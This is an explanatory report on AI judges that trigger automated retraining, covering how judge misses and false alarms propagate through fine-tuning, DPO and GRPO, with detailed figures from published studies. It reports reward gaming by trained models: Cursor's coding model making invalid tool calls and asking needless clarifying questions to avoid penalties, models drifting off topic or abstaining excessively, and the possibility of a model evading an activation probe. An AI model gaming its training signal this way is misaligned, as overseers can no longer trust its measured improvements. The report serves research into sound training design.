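# Using an AI judge to trigger automated training: how reliable it is and how its errors spread

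## How a judge-triggered training loop works

A judge-triggered training loop retrains one language model using the verdicts of another. The second model, the judge, flags outputs from the first that it classifies as hallucinated (fluent but invented), wrong or unsafe. A rule then turns the verdicts into training data. No person checks each verdict, so the first model is trained on the judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

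Teams build such loops because there are too many outputs for people to review. Expert annotators put substantial effort into annotating a few thousand outputs for each of the collections used in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what a judge needs to see. A deployed system can produce that many in seconds.

### One round

An assistant that answers employees' questions about company policy could be trained in repeated rounds. Engineers first collect its answers, either by logging its replies to real users or by sampling new answers to a stored set of questions, often several per question. The judge then reads each answer and flags or passes it. Many judges instead return a score between 0 and 1, which a cut-off turns into a verdict. Next, a selection rule picks what enters training. It might keep every passed answer, only the best of eight answers to each question, or only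 flagged answers that have a corrected version. A training algorithm uses this selection to change the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds), making some outputs more probable and others less. Finally, the new model goes into service, and its answers form the next batch.

The loop differs from ordinary data cleaning because it repeats. In the second round, the judge evaluates a model that its earlier verdicts have shaped.

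Operators usually test the updated model before redeploying it. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White et al., 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that retrains small models on their logged failures. It accepts a retrained model only if the model scores at least 0.96 on those failures (a default that the system can lower) and newly fails no more than two cases that the old model got right. If an LLM judge identified the failures, the same judge scores the new model on them with the same criteria, and the cases the new model must still get right are ones the judge passed earlier. A fault that the judge cannot detect therefore passes the test, and may even count as behaviour to preserve.

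### What can serve as the judge

The simplest judge is a general language model with instructions. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for its grading tools, describes a prompt template that the developer writes and the platform fills in with the output being judged and, optionally, a reference answer known to be correct. In OpenAI's sample prompt, an exact match scores 1, an answer somewhat similar in meaning scores 0.5, and anything else scores 0. The tools also include rules that need no model, such as an exact comparison of two strings.

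A trained classifier learns its verdicts from labelled examples. A reward model is similar, but it learns a score from pairs of responses that people have ranked. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model at Meta, where engineers improved the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 model versions. They built the reward model by training Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's language models, on annotators' rankings of alternative replies. The method is the same as for removing faults, though Meta's goal was to increase engagement.

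The third option uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, rather than the text itself. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) defines a probe as an external classifier that maps these internal representations to some concept, in this case hallucination. Because the model already computes the activations, a probe adds very little computation, but it has to learn from labels. *Features as Rewards* (2026) takes its labels from an expensive grading pipeline built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and trains probes to imitate it, so the probes can pick up Gemini's errors as well as make their own. In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), a small critic scores outputs from the size of the signals in the model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. The critic stays frozen during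 training to keep the scoring standard fixed as the model changes.

Any of these judges can work with or without supporting material, and this choice may matter more than the type of judge. With a reference answer, the judge only has to decide whether two answers agree. With retrieved documents, it can check each claim against a text. With neither, it has to rely on what it learned in training. The worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide supplies both. The grader's prompt contains a fictional company's full security policy and a reference answer, and the grader assigns 0 to any answer that hallucinates policy details. Builders often supply less. In the question-answering test of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the judge was given the question but not the source knowledge, and the system performed worse at the end than at the start.

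### Two errors with confusing names

The judge's miss rate, m, is the share of bad outputs that it passes, and its false-alarm rate, a, is the share of good outputs that it flags. Youden's index, 1 − m − a, measures how far the judge beats chance. The precision of the flagged set is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, and it depends on both rates and on how common bad outputs are.

Readers of the research literature need some care here, because "false positive" has two opposite meanings in it.

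| What happens | Name of the error | Papers on verifiers | Papers on detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge passes a bad output | Missed fault | False positive | False negative |
| The judge flags a good output | False alarm | False negative | False positive |

"False positive" means opposite errors in research on verifiers and research on detectors. A verifier's positive verdict means that the answer is right, so *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response. A detector's positive verdict means that it found what it was built to find. When Atreja and colleagues report that extra training on spam gave their spam filter new false positives, they mean ordinary messages that the filter marked as spam. A low false-positive rate therefore means few missed faults in a verifier study and few false alarms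 in a detector study.

### From verdict to weights

The judge's verdicts affect the model's weights through imitation of the outputs it passes, training that uses the outputs it flags, and reinforcement learning. Wrongly passing an output and wrongly flagging one cause different kinds of harm in each method.

The most direct way to train on a judge's verdicts is to imitate the replies it passed. At Meta, Nie and colleagues sampled several replies to each user prompt, scored them all with the reward model and kept the top reply if its score cleared a threshold. They used the kept replies for supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the exact text in the training set. If the judge misses a fault, the faulty reply becomes an example for the model to copy. A false alarm only removes a good example, which does little harm unless the judge keeps discarding the same sort of answer.

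Another route is to train against the flagged outputs or on corrected versions of them. Engineers can train against them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Meta used DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes. False alarms do more harm here, since each one can push the model away from a good answer.

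On the same route, a flagged output can instead return to training in corrected form. Each log entry in Pioneer Agent holds the input, the model's output, a corrected output, the verdict and the judge's reasoning. The system trains on the corrections, along with near-miss cases that have a different right answer and a sample of older training data. This method depends on the corrections being right. Atreja and colleagues tested what happens when they aren't by simulating a careless operator who retrains on everything in the logs. About 30% of the noisy failures had no correction, so the model trained on its own wrong answers. About half of the poisoned inputs, such as those with false premises or swapped numbers, had a wrong correction. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first batch of logs, 15% of which was poisoned. Pioneer Agent, which filters out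 poisoned cases and rolls back bad updates, rose from 75.9% to 77.6% at the same stage. The experiment used synthetic logs, and bad inputs as well as bad corrections caused the damage, so the results don't show how much of it came from the judge.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gets its corrections from the model itself. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, when its coding model calls a tool that does not exist, engineers insert a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model give the wrong tool a lower probability. Training then shifts the probabilities the model gives without the hint towards those it gave with the hint, but only for that turn.

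The remaining route is reinforcement learning, where the verdict becomes a reward: 1 for a pass, 0 for a flag. A widely used method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each answer an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes that answer's probability up or down:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

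Suppose the judge's verdicts on four answers are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely.

Suppose the second answer was actually bad and the judge missed it. Correct verdicts of 1, 0, 0, 0 would have produced advantages of about +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Because of the missed fault, training makes the bad answer more likely instead of less likely, and it reinforces the only good answer less strongly. If all four verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, whether or not the judge was right. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including faulty answers.

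An operator can combine these routes. Meta's loop ran supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Its engineers chose a variant of GRPO for the last stage after it gave better engagement in live tests.

### What starts the training

"Trigger" can refer to two designs. In the first, the judge's verdict on each output determines how training uses that output. For example, a pass adds the answer to the training set, or a flag lowers its reward. Training itself runs continuously or on a schedule. In the second, the judge monitors a stream of outputs, and a training run begins only when the measured fault rate crosses a limit.

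If training starts only when the measured fault rate passes a limit, the judge's errors also affect whether training happens at all. The measured rate includes false alarms as well as real faults, so a judge that flags 6% of good outputs will push it past a 5% limit even if the model makes no mistakes. A judge that misses most faults may never trigger training.

*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system close to this second design, for auditing shipping records. The software groups similar errors, and a new round begins once a group reaches five cases. The system rewrites decision rules, not model weights, and human auditors still review every case. Arize's *Self-Improving Agents*, a vendor's page, describes a mixed design in which an LLM judge finds failures in live traffic, people annotate the critical ones, and fine-tuning starts automatically as new examples arrive.

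### Loops in production

Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, is one of the fullest published accounts of a live loop. The company serves a version of its coding model to users, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from their interactions, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no significant regression, the new version goes live. The cycle takes about five hours. In live comparisons, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

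Cursor's loop takes its verdicts from user behaviour rather than from a model, but it otherwise works the same way and has the same weak points. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. The selection rule caused this problem, so even a perfect judge would not have prevented it. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. Engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

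OpenAI sold the judge-as-reward version as a service. A customer supplied prompts and a grader, and the platform sampled several responses per prompt, scored them and updated the weights. OpenAI is now closing the service, and existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Microsoft lists a similar service for two OpenAI models, one of them by invitation only.

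NVIDIA's *Build Efficient AI Agents Through Model Distillation* describes a template the company publishes, called a data flywheel. The software logs a large model's responses to real traffic, removes duplicates, and trains smaller models to copy the rest, on a schedule or on demand. An LLM judge then scores the smaller models to help developers choose one. The judge does not select the training data, so it doesn't filter out the large model's mistakes before the smaller models train on them.

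NVIDIA used an LLM judge to help select training data for its internal assistant, which serves over 30,000 employees. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team retrained the component that routes each question to one of seven specialised experts. The judge flagged 140 routings as wrong, but only 32 of them were. The paper reports that the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but on these counts 77% is the share of its flags that were false alarms. The team added only the 32 real corrections to 729 existing examples, and the resulting small router matched the 96% accuracy of a model nearly nine times its size. If all 140 flags had gone straight into training, 108 of them would have marked a correct routing as a mistake.

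## Detecting hallucinations and training against them

A judge that looks for hallucinations has to decide whether statements are true, and the wording rarely helps, because an invented date looks just like a real one. The judge has to compare each statement with documents it retrieves, facts it learned in training, or signals from inside the model that wrote the answer. For some statements, none of these is enough, and whether the judge flags or passes them has a large effect on what the model learns.

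### Checking an answer claim by claim

The standard way to check a long answer is to split it into small claims and test each one. VeriScore, a published method, does this in three steps. First, a language model extracts every statement that someone could look up. Next, a search engine finds documents relevant to each claim. Finally, a language model reads the documents and labels the claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The answer's score is the share of its claims that the documents support.

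The original software can take two minutes to check one answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 GPUs.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can make a true claim impossible to verify. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an extraction prompt that tells the model to replace each pronoun with a name, but to leave the pronoun if the answer never gives the name. The verification prompt then labels a claim inconclusive if it refers to "Emily" or "the approach" and nothing shows which one is meant. A true sentence therefore counts against the answer if splitting removes the context that identifies its subject.

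Missing evidence has the same effect. If the search finds nothing useful, the claim is inconclusive. Since the score counts only supported claims, a true statement about an obscure person lowers the score as much as an invented one. These false alarms are systematic because they fall mostly on subjects with little web coverage.

Even a strong model with live web search leaves many claims undecided. *Features as Rewards* used Gemini 2.5 Pro in this way to check about 5 million claims. It found 65.5% supported, 22.9% unsupported and 11.6% impossible to settle, including claims on which two separate runs of Gemini disagreed.

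### Comparing the whole answer with documents

Chen, Asai and colleagues don't split the answer. Before training, they ran a Google search for each prompt, using an existing answer from their dataset as the query, and stored up to ten pages. They dropped any prompt with fewer than three pages. During training, the software retrieves the eight stored passages most relevant to the model's new answer. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, then checks the whole answer against those passages for contradictions. The reward, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, is 0 if Qwen3-32B finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

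This binary judge is prompted to give full marks to information that the documents don't mention, as long as nothing in them contradicts it. It therefore misses invented details that the documents don't cover. VeriScore counts missing evidence against a claim, so it can raise false alarms instead.

An all-or-nothing verdict also changes how a judge's errors add up. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of true claims, and its errors are independent, it would fail 26% of correct answers that contain 30 claims (1 − 0.99³⁰). If it also misses half of all false claims, an answer with five false claims would still pass only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). A real judge's errors are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Answers full of errors seldom pass, but long, careful answers fail fairly often, which rewards the model for writing less.

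### Judging from memory

A judge without documents to check against may make the same factual errors as the model it judges. It may also reward something other than accuracy. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a general judge that rated answers from 0 to 10 for overall quality. In one of their examples, correcting the factual error in an answer raised its rating by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to thoroughness.

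Even when a prompt asks specifically about facts, an AI judge may still score something else. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score factuality. One test prompt asked for help in breaking a government agency's encryption. The compliant answer contained hardly any factual claims, but GPT-4o-mini gave it 1 out of 10 for factuality on the grounds that it promoted illegal acts. It gave a refusal 9.

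There is little evidence on how often these judges agree with people. Chaduvula and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's assessments with human annotations on a sample of outputs and found a correlation of 0.8. That means the judge ranks answers much as people do, but a correlation gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many wrong labels will enter training. *Features as Rewards* reports a manual check of over 500 of Gemini's labels but no agreement rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human validation, and cite an estimated cost of $4 per response.

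Agreement between judges is easier to measure. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three large models from different developers score the same trained model, and got hallucination rates between 18.2% and 20.2%. This makes it unlikely that the result depends on one judge's quirks, though the three could still share mistakes.

### Reading the model's activations

Probes can check claims without a search for each one. In *Features as Rewards*, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used them to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The researchers had Gemma write long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history, then used Gemini's verdicts on the claims in those answers as labels for the probes.

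The system first finds the claims with a localization probe, which uses the activations at each token to predict whether that token belongs to the same claim as the one before it. A classification probe then uses the activations across the whole claim to estimate the probability that it is a hallucination. The system flags the claim if the estimate is at least 0.7.

Gemma next receives the flagged claim in a separate context and must write a short continuation that maintains, retracts or corrects it. Of the claims that Gemini had found unsupported, the untrained model maintained 39.5% and tried to correct 47.7%, but only 14.7% of the corrections that Gemini graded fixed the error.

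Two more probes supply the reward. One estimates the probability that a correction fixed the claim, and the other the probability that a retraction withdrew the right thing. Both were trained on Gemini's grades. Because retractions are easier, the researchers multiplied the reward for retractions by 0.65 and adjusted it during training to keep the mix near 60% corrections and 40% retractions. A copy of the original Gemma also checks that the text is readable and specific. Maintaining a claim earns no reward, even if the claim was true.

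**How accurate the probes are.** On validation data, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that it scores a random hallucinated claim above a random sound one 94% of the time. It did less well in use. When the system inserted the model's responses into the answer, 85% of the probe's flags were right, but it caught only 56% of hallucinated claims. It raised about 0.9 false alarms per answer. The answers contained about 50 claims that Gemini did not mark as unsupported, so the false-alarm rate was roughly 2% and Youden's index about 0.54.

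Part of the gap is due to the cut-off of 0.7, which the researchers did not tune and which does not affect AUC. The probe also had to use the localization probe's claim boundaries instead of Gemini's, and activations from the trained model, which differ from those it was trained on. The researchers describe the probes as well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of claims scored 0.7 are hallucinations. They show this in a chart but give no number for the calibration error.

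The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations when the system picks the best of 32 candidate responses to each flag. Averages over three training runs show how this reduction breaks down.

| Set-up | Hallucinated claims per answer | Points of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
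| Same, after removing resolved claims and adding sound claims that it wrongly changed | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the 10 points in the second row would remain if an operator switched the probes off. The model made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so making fewer claims doesn't explain those 10 points. The other 35 points come from the inserted text, which seems to make the model more careful in the rest of the answer. This effect needs no training. The original Gemma already hallucinated about 31% less with the same probes and its own corrections inserted. The 58% reduction is therefore the combined effect of the trained model and the live probes, and Gemini, which provided the training labels, also measured it.

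Before training, when the probe wrongly flagged a true claim, Gemma stood by the claim 29% to 44% of the time. After training, it almost never did, because maintaining a claim earned no reward. Nearly every false alarm now leads the model to withdraw or rewrite a true claim, which happens about once per answer. The 58% figure is already net of this damage.

A wrong retraction sometimes disrupts the rest of the answer. In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model wrongly retracted a statement by saying that it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had said. The researchers found this kind of derailment in about 3% of answers.

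A model trained against a probe on its own activations could learn to change those activations while still writing the same false text. To prevent this, the researchers feed the model's text to a frozen copy of the original Gemma and run the reward probes on the copy's activations, so the trained model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. Another option is to retrain the detector alongside the model. After training, the researchers also ran the probes on the trained model's activations, and the choice of activations made almost no difference to how many claims got fixed or retracted. They conclude that fixing claims was easier for the model than evading the probe, but say this could change with more training. Freezing also doesn't stop a model from misleading the probe through the text itself.

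The probes judged responses much better than Gemma did when asked directly. When the untrained model proposed 256 responses to each flagged claim, choosing among them with the probes resolved about 34% of the hallucinations that the system had caught, compared with 22% using Gemma's own ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training the model on Gemma's ratings made it hallucinate more. The probes were also far cheaper. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

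### Rewarding the share of true claims

Once a judge can check claims, the obvious reward is the share of claims that are true. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that a model can raise this share without giving better answers. It can say less, because a single safe fact scores as well as fifty correct ones. It can also change the subject. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

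The researchers measured these effects by training Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, with different rewards. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, so 50% means no change. Each figure is an average over six sets of questions.

| Reward | Supported claims, share | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
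| Share of true claims | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share, plus a bonus for detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share, plus a bonus for relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The detail bonus was meant to stop the model from saying too little. It improved both factual measures but made the answers worse, because the model padded them with true but general statements. The relevance bonus, which a language model awards if it prefers the new answer to the original model's, fixed most of this problem and lowered accuracy by less than two points. In these runs, drifting off topic was a larger problem than saying too little. Even when the reward was only the share of true claims, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer.

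This drift occurred because the reward did not measure whether the facts answered the question. The facts about immigration law were correct, and the judge was right to pass them, so a more accurate judge would not have prevented the drift.

### Rewarding answers with no contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared their binary reward with VeriScore and with the plain quality judge. They trained Qwen3-8B with each one.

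| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Plain quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

The long-answer column averages results on two test sets, one of biographies and one of questions about varied, often rare subjects. The binary reward cut the rate on biographies alone from 76.2% to 45.8%. The short-answer column averages results on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers to everyday requests.

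The plain judge made long answers less accurate while slightly improving the AlpacaEval score. An operator who watched only general quality would have considered the run a success.

Training with VeriScore as the reward removed nearly as many false claims from long answers as training with the binary reward, but it lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the binary reward. On biographies, the model trained with the binary reward went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, mostly by dropping incorrect ones, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

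Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the reward worked best when it was both binary and based on the whole answer. When they turned VeriScore into a pass or fail with a threshold of 0.5, answer quality still fell. A version of VeriScore that penalised only contradicted claims led the model towards correct but less relevant statements. When the judge used for the binary reward read the same documents but gave a rating from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that the judge scored highly.

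However, Chen, Asai and colleagues do not mention a relevance bonus in their description of the VeriScore run, and that bonus restored answer quality in the experiments with Llama. The binary reward clearly beats a claim score alone, but it may not beat one combined with a relevance bonus.

The binary reward also has a loophole. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer, and the model never gains reward by risking an answer instead. A second term in the training objective, a penalty for drifting away from the original model, keeps the model from exploiting this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

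With a suitable penalty, the model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. It chose which questions to decline fairly well, as the share of its answers that were right rose from 22.3% before training to 40.2% on PopQA, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA. It also kept its underlying knowledge. When the prompt required a guess, it scored 20.6% on PopQA, compared with 20.2% before training.

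### How false alarms teach a model not to answer

Wei and colleagues score a correct answer +1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. Under GRPO, the advantage of abstaining then depends on the other answers in the group. If the group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer gets −1, so the model learns to abstain on that question. If the other answer is correct, the signs reverse and the model learns to answer. With a binary reward, where anything except a correct answer earns −1, an abstention and a wrong answer score the same and the model learns nothing from the pair.

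They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages. The original model answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. The two-way reward raised correct answers to 60.3% but left 39.5% wrong, because the model almost stopped abstaining. With the three-way reward, the model answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly, and abstained on 24.0%.

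Wei and colleagues got those results with a language model as the judge, then replaced it with a simple rule-based checker. Wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but the truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, was −3.6. The model therefore got essentially nothing right and abstained on about 96% of questions.

Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model's ability to recognise partly correct answers and small errors. They do not report the checker's error rates, but a short calculation shows how false alarms could produce this result. Suppose the model has probability p of being right, and the judge makes random errors at rates m and a. A correct answer earns 1 − 2a on average, and a wrong one earns 2m − 1. Abstaining earns 0. If the judge is better than chance, answering pays only when

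p > (1 − 2m) ÷ (2 × (1 − m − a))

With a perfect judge, the model gains more from answering than from abstaining when its confidence is above 50%. If the judge flags 30% of correct answers and misses no faults, this threshold rises to 71%. If it flags 50% of correct answers, the threshold reaches 100%, so the model gains nothing by answering even when it is certain. A rule that looks for an exact string could easily flag that many correct answers, since people can write the same date or name in several ways. Missed faults lower the threshold. If the judge passes 30% of wrong answers and raises no false alarms, the threshold falls to 29%.

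False alarms are hard to notice in a loop that measures only hallucinations, because the hallucination rate falls and the training appears to be working even while the model declines questions it could answer. An operator also has to track correct answers and abstentions.

A judge's prompt can itself cause false alarms. Chaduvula and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label training answers, with a prompt that calls for an "extremely strict" judge. The judge flags factual errors and anything vague, incomplete, unsupported or unverifiable. It gets no documents, so in practice a statement is "unverifiable" if GPT-4o-mini can't confirm it from memory. A correct answer can therefore fail because it is short or its subject is obscure.

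These labels then determine which answers the model learns to prefer. Chaduvula and colleagues use a modified form of DPO to train on existing pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as preferred. If the judge flags the preferred answer and passes the other, the software reverses the preference. Training also gives extra weight to pairs with only one flagged answer. Wrongly flagging a good answer can therefore reverse a correct preference and increase that pair's influence on the model.

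How much harm this did is unclear. On held-out questions from the same source, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, but GPT-4o-mini was also the judge for that test, with a more lenient prompt. On AlpacaEval's questions, the same model's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, while the rates of six other models changed slightly, some up and some down. The best evidence of a real gain comes from the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with known answers. This form needs no judge, and Qwen2.5-14B's score on it rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. When the model wrote its own answers to the same test, they matched the reference answers slightly less well than before, which Chaduvula and colleagues attribute to more cautious and concise replies.

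## Detecting wrong answers

Many questions in mathematics, science and programming have a known right answer. For these, a judge can compare the model's final answer with a stored reference answer instead of searching for evidence on every claim. The judge can be a fixed rule or a language model. If there is no reference answer, a language model has to judge the solution by reading it. These three kinds of judge err in different directions, and their accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well a model learns from them.

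### Matching answers by rule

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and tests whether it equals the reference. Simple checkers compare text, while better ones also test whether two expressions are mathematically equal. Rule-based checkers seldom pass a wrong answer, but they often reject a right answer written in an unexpected form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference is 1/3.

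*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels on a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong model. Over 99% of the answers the checkers passed were right, but the checkers wrongly flagged 14% of right answers on average, and up to 22% on a difficult dataset. If half of all answers are right, these averages imply that the checkers missed fewer than 1% of wrong answers.

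Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics because there are more ways to phrase the same answer. On a set of general science questions, one checker marked 53% of right answers as wrong. The checkers also made this mistake more often with stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of software. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) collected 307,420 verdicts from four widely used checkers. She rewrote answers in forms guaranteed to be equivalent, so every rejection is provably a false alarm without human review. Gupta and Joshi report that the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and that two configurations of one library disagreed on 49.9% of them. One checker also systematically accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. The acceptance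 rates come from artificial rewrites, so they don't show how often a checker would reject right answers from a real model.

Correct answers can make up a large share of the flagged set. *TinyV* puts wrongly rejected answers in a large mathematics dataset at over 38%. Gupta and Joshi report more exactly that 38.5% of the 226,000 answers the rule rejected were correct. This is a share of flagged answers, not a false-alarm rate. It is the more useful number for an operator who trains against flagged answers, because it means that more than a third of that training would push the model away from correct answers.

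Some of these errors come from the reference answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a project in which researchers built a set of wrong labels from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, then found that 16.4% of those answers were right. Either the answer key was incomplete or the equality check had failed.

Rules that test only part of what makes an answer right have the opposite weakness: they accept some wrong answers. A programming task usually comes with a few public tests, and a program that fails one is certainly wrong, but a program can pass them all and still contain a bug. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, ran such tests on programs written by two small Qwen3 models. The tests flagged 82% to 91% of the wrong programs and none of the right ones, but 20% to 67% of the programs that passed were wrong, depending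 on the benchmark. For logic puzzles, a rule that checked only the format and a few constraints caught 35% to 56% of wrong solutions.

### Asking a model to compare

A language model given the reference answer can recognise that 180 minutes is 3 hours, which a rule may miss. But it has no fixed test of equality and sometimes passes answers that don't match. Gupta and Joshi report error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker had a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and missed no wrong answers, while a language model had a false-alarm rate of 16.2% and missed 33.6% of wrong answers.

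That result doesn't hold for every model. Huang and colleagues tested a range of small judges on the hardest cases, the answers that a rule had already flagged. The best judge, a model trained for the task, recovered 86% of the right answers among these, and 90% of the answers it passed were right. An untrained mathematics model of the same size recovered 54%, and only 67% of the answers it passed were right.

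Model judges can also lean towards rejecting answers. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) estimated the error rates of existing reward models before training with them. According to Gupta and Joshi, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, missed 2.0% of wrong answers but flagged 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in this test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, so the miss rate in real training could be higher.

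### Judging without a reference

A judge without a reference answer can try to solve the problem itself, but some problems will be too hard for it. If it can't solve the problem, it can only check the solution for mistakes. A wrong solution from a capable model often has no obvious mistake, because each step resembles a step in a correct solution. The verdict then mostly depends on how plausible the solution looks.

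Xu and colleagues had each of two Qwen3 models look for errors in its own solutions to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, and passed every solution in which the model found none. The smaller model flagged only 12.5% of its wrong solutions and the larger one 8.8%. The solutions they flagged were wrong 96% to 97% of the time.

Filtering with such a judge barely improves the data. The reported shares imply that about 49% of the smaller model's solutions were wrong before filtering. Of those that passed, 46% were still wrong. The table compares this judge with those above. The false-alarm rates in its last two rows are calculated from the published shares.

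| Judge | Test | Missed faults | False alarms | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with reference | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model with reference | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Artificial wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B on its own solutions | OlympiadBench | 87.5% | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B on its own solutions | OlympiadBench | 91.2% | 0.2% | 0.09 |

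The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. The Qwen3 models also had a lenient instruction to pass a solution unless they could identify a specific error.

Without a reference answer, judges raise false alarms mainly on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe one judge that flagged as wrong 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A training loop that relied on this judge would discard correct solutions mainly on the problems where the model has most to learn. The judge also caught far fewer wrong solutions when they came from stronger models.

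Since flags were much more reliable than passes in their tests, Xu and colleagues developed a training method that uses only the flags. It lowers the probability of flagged answers and never directly rewards passed ones. The number of passes in a group only determines how strongly the method acts, and if every answer is flagged, the method does nothing.

They measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Averaged over five benchmarks, mostly of programming, their method raised the smaller model's share from 46.9% to 52.9%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 48.9%. When the models judged their own olympiad solutions, the smaller model reached 75.3% with this method and 74.4% with GRPO, but the larger one reached 76.5% with this method and 77.0% with GRPO. The flags covered only a tenth of the wrong solutions, which may be too little information for either method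 to gain much.

### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

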